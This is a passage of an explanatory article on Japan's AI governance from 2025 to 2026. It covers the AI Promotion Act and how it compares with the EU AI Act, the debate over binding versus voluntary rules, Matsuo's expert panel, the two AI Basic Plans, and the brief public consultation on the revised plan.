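The government sent its bill to parliament on February 28. It is short, with 28 articles in four chapters, according to a newsletter by Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer who sat on the study group. In an editorial, The Japan News' *AI Bill* (2025), the Yomiuri Shimbun accepted that the bill changed policy, but argued that the government was still putting development first and that parliament should consider making the bill more effective. The LDP, its partner Komeito and two opposition parties voted for the bill in a lower house committee, while the Communists and Reiwa voted against it, according to Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Shiokawa calls for banning military use of AI* (2025). Parliament passed the bill on May 28, and the law came fully into force on September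 1.

The Act created an AI Strategy Headquarters. The prime minister leads it, and every minister is a member. The headquarters can ask other public bodies to cooperate. The government must draw up an AI Basic Plan, which sets the direction for research, computing facilities, training and the use of AI. The Act itself contains no subsidies.

Article 13 requires the state to prepare guidelines on the proper development and use of AI, in line with international norms. Under Article 16, the state gathers information, analyses cases in which AI has harmed people's rights or interests, and works out responses. It can then give companies guidance, advice and information. According to the official outline of the Act, businesses "must" cooperate with government measures, but they face no penalty under the Act if they refuse. A review clause lets the government revisit the Act and add measures if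 necessary.

Matsuo repeated his argument about Japan's room to grow when the council met that June. 内閣府's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025) also includes an unattributed comment that Japan had kept up so far and should now go on the attack. This comment was probably Matsuo's too, because the minutes record comments from five members, only four attended besides him, and his own summary of the discussion covers the other four.

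Unlike Japan's AI Promotion Act, the European Union's AI Act bans some uses, such as most systems that infer employees' emotions at work, and places strict duties on high-risk uses such as hiring. Developers of general-purpose models have also had duties since August 2025. Fines for the worst violations can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Technical standards have more force than in Japan, because a company that follows the official European ones is legally presumed to comply with the Act. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing many of the duties on high-risk systems, which had been due to start in August 2026.

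### A deepfake service under Japanese law

Suppose a website lets users upload a photograph of a classmate or colleague and returns a fake sexual image. Under the AI Promotion Act, officials can study the harm, ask the operator how the system works and what safeguards it has, and advise it to block such requests. They cannot use the Act to fine the operator for ignoring them or order it to close the site. They might name the operator publicly, which would worry an established company far more than an anonymous one. ビジネスと人権リソースセンター's *日本:国会提出予定のAI法案、人権侵害などに関わったAI事業者名を公表できるようにする方針* (2025) carries a report by the Jiji news agency that the government planned to publish the names of malicious operators but leave penalties out of the bill.

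Only other laws can force anyone to act. Police can investigate people who distribute obscene images or damage someone's reputation, and victims can sue for damages. The privacy commission can enforce the privacy law if the operator has broken it. A separate law requires large online platforms to deal with removal requests faster and to publish how they handle them. This may help a victim whose picture is spreading on social media, but it does less about a small site that makes the pictures.

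The AI Guidelines for Business are relevant to the company whose model the site uses. A responsible developer would test whether its model produces such images and restrict the model if it does, but the guidelines are not binding. The hardest case is an operator abroad that supplies only the tool and leaves its users to spread the images.

The lower house committee recognised the problem when it approved the bill. In its resolution, it called for strict enforcement of existing laws against deepfake pornography, especially images of children, and for more requests to websites to delete illegal material. It also told the government to study how to make these measures more effective and to act on the results.

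### The case for light rules

Supporters of Japan's approach usually cite speed first, as Murakami did in April 2024. One council member said in June 2025 that amending the privacy law had shown how much effort a revision takes, and that the debate behind a new law may be years out of date by the time the law takes effect.

But at the study group's first meeting, members had suggested ways to keep a statute current. One member suggested leaving the details to ministerial orders and technical standards, and another pointed to the privacy law, which the government must review every three years. The AI Promotion Act is itself a counterexample, since Parliament passed it less than ten months after the study group first met, about as long as officials had taken to prepare the business guidelines.

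A defender of the Act could reply that it passed quickly because it requires so little. A binding law must define whom it covers, and a member warned in August 2024 that a threshold based on computing power would need great care. This is a good reason to keep such thresholds out of a statute, but a much weaker reason to reject a simple duty to report serious incidents, which would not go out of date when the technology changed.

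In *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (2025), the legal scholar Kyoko Yoshinaga explains why Japanese companies might comply with guidelines without the threat of fines. Companies fear a damaged reputation, the loss of government support and stricter rules later. Leading firms also sit on the committees that write the guidelines, which commits them to the result. She reports that many technology companies were already following the three sets of guidelines that came before the current one.

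Experts who worked with Matsuo gave some of the best evidence against this claim. One study group member, who favoured restraint in making binding law, said that foreign companies turned to another subject when told that the business guidelines carried no penalty. Another said that Japanese employers did not appear to follow an OECD principle, which Japan had helped to write, that lets people challenge decisions AI makes about them. At the deep learning association's 2022 session, a participant said that only one or two companies had gone through the process for a voluntary "smart plant" certificate, because firms disliked new things and did the minimum necessary.

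Defenders of the law usually answer that the major developers do comply, and that the absence of penalties has advantages. A council member argued in June 2025 that authorities with strong powers often hesitate to use them in unclear cases, and that without penalties, officials and companies could raise problems early and investigate them openly. This may well be true of companies that want to protect their reputations, but it does not help with a company that has no reputation to protect. Yoshinaga herself accepts that the government may need stronger measures if trust fails. Two of the pressures she describes, the loss of support and the threat of stricter rules, also come from the state, so "voluntary" compliance depends partly on companies believing that the state could tighten the law.

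The worry about "too compliant" companies is not a clear argument for soft law either. If firms give up on AI whenever a rule looks risky, vague guidelines may deter them as much as a statute would. Matsuo complained about projects stalled by legal doubt, and Habuka likewise says that many companies were looking for clear guidance so that they could decide whether to use AI at all. Both men describe a need for clarity, which binding rules can sometimes provide better than guidelines.

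Supporters also argue that existing laws cover the serious harms. Habuka says AI mostly amplifies familiar risks, so the regulators who know medicine, finance or transport should handle it in those fields. Japan also amends these laws. Yoshinaga notes that its road traffic law now allows self-driving cars under certain conditions, and that its financial law requires high-speed algorithmic traders to register and manage their risks.

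This works best where a regulator already exists. It is harder to apply to hiring, where a study group member argued that inaccurate or unexplained AI scores can harm job applicants in ways that privacy law was not written to address. It is harder still to apply to large general-purpose models, because one model can be used in every sector at once. Habuka says the interim report's list of dangers included easier access to information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and easier production of computer viruses. Existing law can punish someone who carries out an attack, but it does not require developers to test models for these abilities before release. Japan AISI publishes advice on such tests, but Habuka describes it as a body for promoting AI, not a regulator.

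The best defense of the Act is that it was a beginning. It gives the government a way to collect evidence, and the study group promised to keep examining the rules. Whether that is enough depends on the type of harm. Officials can correct the rules after finding that a hiring tool is biased, but that may be too late if a model has already helped someone make a weapon.

Public opinion also complicates the economic argument. The government's outline of the bill cited a 2023 survey by the consultancy KPMG in which 77% of people in Japan thought AI needed regulation and only 13% thought current rules made it safe to use, compared with 30% in the United States. It also cited a survey in which 9% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States. If unease partly explains that gap, as Habuka believes it does for businesses, stronger safeguards might speed up the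 adoption Matsuo wants.

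## The expert panel, the AI Basic Plan and the UN science panel, 2025 to 2026

The AI Promotion Act left much of Japan's AI policy to a plan that the government still had to write. On September 12, 2025, the AI Strategy Headquarters set up the Expert Panel on AI Strategy to advise on the plan. A week later the members elected Matsuo as chair, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes of the panel's first meeting (2025).

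Sixteen members attended, many of whom had served on the two earlier bodies. They included executives from Sony, NEC and the AI startups Sakana AI and ABEJA, as well as legal scholars, practising lawyers and Akiko Murakami, the head of Japan AISI. Officials usually explain a draft, the members comment in turn, and Matsuo sums up. In November 2025 he proposed six themed working groups, and the members agreed.

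The panel only advises, while the headquarters settles the draft plan and the Cabinet adopts it. But in December 2025 and June 2026, the panel left the final handling of the text to Matsuo. According to its minutes, the headquarters then approved the first draft unchanged at a ten-minute meeting on December 19, 2025. The panel's minutes do not list any changes Matsuo made, so it is hard to tell how much of the wording is his.

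### "Time to counterattack"

At the September meeting, Matsuo said that Japan could compete with the rest of the world if it had the right strategy, and that the time had come to counterattack. The AI minister, Minoru Kiuchi, had opened the meeting with the same slogan, and two executives had repeated it before Matsuo spoke. In November, Arisa Ema, a University of Tokyo researcher, warned that people abroad might misunderstand the word "counterattack", according to the minutes of the second meeting (2025). Yuko Harayama, who heads a Tokyo support centre for international AI experts, said it made Japan look like a country trying to catch up. The government kept the word, but its English translation of the 2026 plan uses "recovery push" instead.

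There were some grounds for optimism. In the examination results that Matsuo presented in April 2025, China's DeepSeek almost matched OpenAI. Ren Ito, a co-founder of Sakana AI, told the panel that developers no longer needed hundreds of billions of yen to enter the field, because they could build cheaper models for particular uses. Masaya Mori, an executive at the advertising group Hakuhodo DY, argued that Japanese manufacturers had engineering data and unwritten know-how that the American technology giants had not yet organised. But Mori also said private investment in AI was about ten times as high in China as in Japan, and about a hundred times as high in the United States.

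That November, Matsuo called AI a central pillar of Japan's future growth. Returning to his shogi comparison, he said that Japan had played the best available moves so far but now needed a strategy with a clearer direction. He wanted the government to spend its budget on combining AI with existing industries and on its own use of AI, so that companies would follow.

Companies have been slowest to adopt AI in some of the fields where Matsuo saw the greatest need. 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026) reports a July 2025 survey of 96,156 workers that officials later showed to the panel. In information and communications, 46.8% said their employer was using or trying out generative AI. The figure was 17.7% in construction, 12.4% in logistics and transport, and 8.9% in medicine and care. Matsuo has long argued that labour shortages give Japan a reason to lead in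 these fields. The survey suggests that a shortage alone does not make employers adopt AI, although it covers generative AI and not the robots he had in mind.

The economy ministry found a similar pattern using material from Matsuo's laboratory. In February 2026, Japanese people used the chatbot Claude more than the world average for computing and office work, but less for transport and food service. These figures cover only one company's product, and officials warned that they did not directly measure how widely people used AI or how much it raised productivity.

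### The first plan and its revision

The Cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan on December 23, 2025. Its theme was "Japan Rebooted" through "Trustworthy AI", and the December 2025 draft grouped its measures under four headings: faster use of AI, stronger development, leadership in governance, and continuous change in society. The plan was to begin with the use of AI, with government employees setting an example by trying Gennai, an in-house generative AI service. Developers would learn what to build from people's experience with AI at work. The government said 180,000 employees were part of this effort by July 2026. The headquarters had also adopted the guidelines on proper development and use that Article 13 of the Act requires.

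According to the minutes of the third meeting (2025), Matsuo praised the first plan as compact and clear but wanted the panel to take its time over numerical targets. Several members worried that organisations would install AI just to raise the adoption rate. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, who had complained in November that the outline gave no investment amounts, now said that figures without evidence would damage the policy's credibility.

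The government released a draft revision of the AI Basic Plan in June 2026. Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) attributed the early review to rapid advances in AI, and reported that the government wrote the draft's warnings about cyberattacks with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's headquarters settled the text on July 10. The Cabinet approved it on July 14, according to MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026).

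The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) keeps the four headings but gives much more attention to AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks themselves. The government now wants every organisation to redesign its work and decisions around AI, a change it calls "AI transformation". It also wants to avoid depending too heavily on any one country or company, for instance by ensuring that government systems can switch between models.

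In a footnote to the Japanese text of the AI Basic Plan (2026), the government projects public and private investment up to fiscal 2040 of 23.1 trillion yen in "vertical AI" (systems built for one field), 10.5 trillion yen in physical AI and 68 trillion yen in the semiconductors that support it. These projections are not budget commitments. Yoshihiro Kawahara, an engineering professor on the panel, told the June meeting that even sums on this scale could only sow seeds, since a single company might need trillions of yen over ten years for a technology such as self-driving cars.

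The government also acknowledged in the plan that Japan's gaps with growing countries in AI use and private investment had widened up to 2025. Matsuo had said that Japan could compete if it had the right strategy. The widening gaps do not refute that, but they show that Japan had a lot of catching up to do.

The revised plan links physical AI to vertical AI in two stages. In a shipyard, for example, a vertical system would first record how experienced workers do their jobs, including things they have never written down. Robots would later use that data to do some of the work. The government wants a Japanese foundation model for robots, more domestic robot makers and stronger suppliers of parts such as motors and sensors. This is close to Matsuo's old argument for combining AI with Japan's hardware, though others on the panel made it too.

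Other members saw obstacles. Ito said in April that it was still unclear where Japan could win in physical AI, and advised trying many things. Fukuoka pointed out that traffic law makes it practically impossible for humanoid robots to walk on public roads.

**Regulatory reform.** All ministries are to review laws and guidelines on the assumption that people will use AI, largely to remove obstacles. For example, the government proposed letting companies share personal data without consent if they use it only for certain kinds of AI development, with financial penalties for breaking the conditions. Other parts of the review could lead to stricter rules. Ministries will examine who is liable when an AI agent causes harm and consider whether the law needs to change to stop people from copying someone's voice without permission. They also promised to keep reviewing the AI Promotion Act.

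**Japan AISI.** In December 2025, Murakami told the panel that her institute had too few people and too little money compared with its foreign counterparts, and proposed doubling both. Under the revised plan, the institute will evaluate advanced models for threats to national security, collect information on incidents and vulnerabilities, and help write safety guidance for agents. The government also promised a way for the institute's findings to change official rules and practice. Takaichi linked this work to a review of the Act when she announced the draft, so that the government could evaluate high-performance AI, according to the prime minister's office (2026). The plan does not specify whether developers would have to hand over their models for testing.

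### Matsuo's three axes

Matsuo made his most specific proposal for the revision on April 9, 2026. The minutes of the fourth meeting (2026) show that he wanted to make the strategy "three-dimensional". On the first axis, foreign partners, Japan would decide what relationship it wanted with the United States, middle powers and the Global South. The second was what the government expected of each domestic group, from students and startups to banks, the media and local governments. The third was policy tools, which he listed as laws, guidelines, qualifications, certification and subsidies. He thought attention to all three would produce a strategy that could win internationally.

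The proposal would make it easier to spot gaps, such as those left by a general promise to promote AI in care. If the government wanted small care homes to use AI agents, the second axis would require it to say what it expected of the homes, their software suppliers and the local authority. The third would require it to choose between paying for the software, certifying it as safe, training staff and changing the law on liability.

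Matsuo listed laws and certification alongside guidelines and subsidies, so he was not ruling out binding rules. But he gave no test for deciding whether a guideline was enough or the country needed a law, the main disagreement in 2024. The government took up parts of his proposal without reorganising the plan around it. The revised plan covers cooperation with the Global South and defines five kinds of AI worker, but it has no overall scheme matching each group with the action expected of it and the tool to encourage it.

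### The revision as a test of agile governance

The government calls its approach "responsible agile governance", and the revision is a good test of whether the cycle of acting, checking and revising works. The Cabinet replaced the first plan in less than seven months, sooner than the yearly review Kiuchi had promised.

When the Cabinet adopted the second plan, the government was still working out how to measure the success of the first. A working group that includes Matsuo was due to start in November 2026, review whether the existing indicators were suitable, and settle the indicators and monitoring methods by March 2027. It will consider, for example, how to measure whether AI has changed the way an organisation works, not just whether the organisation has installed it. The government expects to produce a third plan around June 2027, and that plan would be the first to benefit from this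 work. Until then, the government is revising its plans mainly in response to new technology and expert opinion, with little evidence of whether its own measures worked.

Plans are also easier to revise than laws. Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, told the panel in April 2026 that Japan should keep improving the AI Promotion Act too, because it was hard law and the technology was changing quickly. He was particularly concerned about Article 16, under which companies give the government information voluntarily. He argued that the government needs to make its information-gathering, guidance and advice more effective as AI becomes part of the country's infrastructure.

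Ikegai had already asked in September 2025 for a specific code of conduct for large developers, modelled partly on the Hiroshima AI Process and the EU's code. In November he said that somebody had to check whether companies followed the official guidelines. His criticism is persuasive because it does not depend on predicting which AI risks will prove serious. A government that revises its rules based on evidence needs companies to supply that evidence, and a company with something to hide has the least reason to volunteer it.

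Other members were more cautious about new duties. The lawyer Atsushi Okada wanted the government to use the existing Act as fully as possible, including by quickly investigating malicious infringements. Miho Naganuma of NEC warned against overlapping requirements and said that companies were already improving their own safeguards. These positions are partly compatible with Ikegai's, since the government could use Article 16 more actively now and add a duty to answer if companies refused to cooperate.

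The revised plan partly met Ikegai's concerns. The government promised to use Article 16 more flexibly and to review the Act "actively and constantly". At the panel's June meeting, Matsuo announced a working group on AI institutions, citing the growing risks from AI and cyberattacks, according to the minutes of the sixth meeting (2026). By late October, the group had seven members and an agenda that included amending the Act, as 日本時事新聞 reported.

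Adoption still comes first in the timetable. On October 22, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara asked ministers to agree by the end of the year on a picture of Japan in 2030, principles for regulatory reform and an action plan for spreading AI. According to the prime minister's office's account of the meeting (2026), he left stronger AI governance and other issues to be worked out after New Year, but wanted the review of the Act to go ahead in the meantime.

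### The five-day consultation

Agile governance also depends on listening to the people the rules affect. The government took public comments on the revised plan from June 19 to 23, 2026, which gave organisations three working days to respond.

In its comments on the draft (2026), the Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, objected that the consultation period was far too short for a plan with such wide effects. It accepted that the government had no legal obligation to consult, but asked for about a month. It had already made the same complaint about the consultation on the Article 13 guidelines. Despite that complaint, the new period was shorter than the week allowed in November 2025 for comments on the outlines of the first plan and the guidelines.

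About 9,000 comments arrived, compared with 603 on the first plan. Kimi Onoda, then the minister in charge of AI, thanked the commenters and said the government would take their opinions into account. The minutes of the June 26 meeting record no answer from her or her officials to the complaint about time.

Fukuoka suspected that AI bots had sent many of the comments and called for technical countermeasures. If he was right, the total is a poor measure of how well the consultation worked, since bots can respond overnight while a federation needs time to ask its members. Ema took the content of the comments more seriously, saying that citizens and industry had raised concerns about human rights and the environment. She wanted the government to show clearly that it was willing to talk with the public.

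The panel had discussed the direction of the revision in April, ten weeks before the public saw the draft, so the schedule probably had room for a longer consultation. Another revision within a year would let anyone who misses one round comment on the next, but that would be a more convincing defense of the short deadline if the government gave people longer to comment in each round.

### Matsuo's position on severe risk

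In April 2025 Matsuo pointed out how little researchers understand about what happens inside large neural networks. This makes it harder to rely on his 2015 reassurance that machines pursue the purposes people give them, because it is difficult to check which purposes a network has learned if nobody can see how it reaches its decisions.

As chair of the panel, Matsuo has spoken about risk only in general terms. In November 2025 he said that AI required a "very careful and responsible" response, and in June 2026 he cited growing risks when he announced the working group on institutions. Officials later described the group's task in stronger language, saying they wanted it to consider how misuse of high-performance AI, or unexpected behaviour by it, could seriously endanger people's lives. "Unexpected behaviour" could include a loss of human control, but the phrase came from the officials,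 not Matsuo.

The minutes of the panel's first four meetings and its sixth record no comment by Matsuo on superintelligence, loss of control or slowing the development of the most advanced models, but they are summaries, and his remarks in them are short. He discussed superintelligence in his 2025 message to SoftBank's investors. The panel met again on October 26, 2026, but the Cabinet Office had not published the minutes by November 9, so anything he said there about that autumn's AI incidents was not yet public.

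It is also unconfirmed whether Matsuo signed the best-known public statements on AI risk. These include the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning about extinction from that May. A missing signature would not show that he disagreed, since people decline to sign for many reasons.

In February 2026, Matsuo joined the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and assess evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, without prescribing policy. The panel issued a joint preliminary report in July 2026, so the report's conclusions about severe risks or loss of control cannot be taken as Matsuo's personal views.
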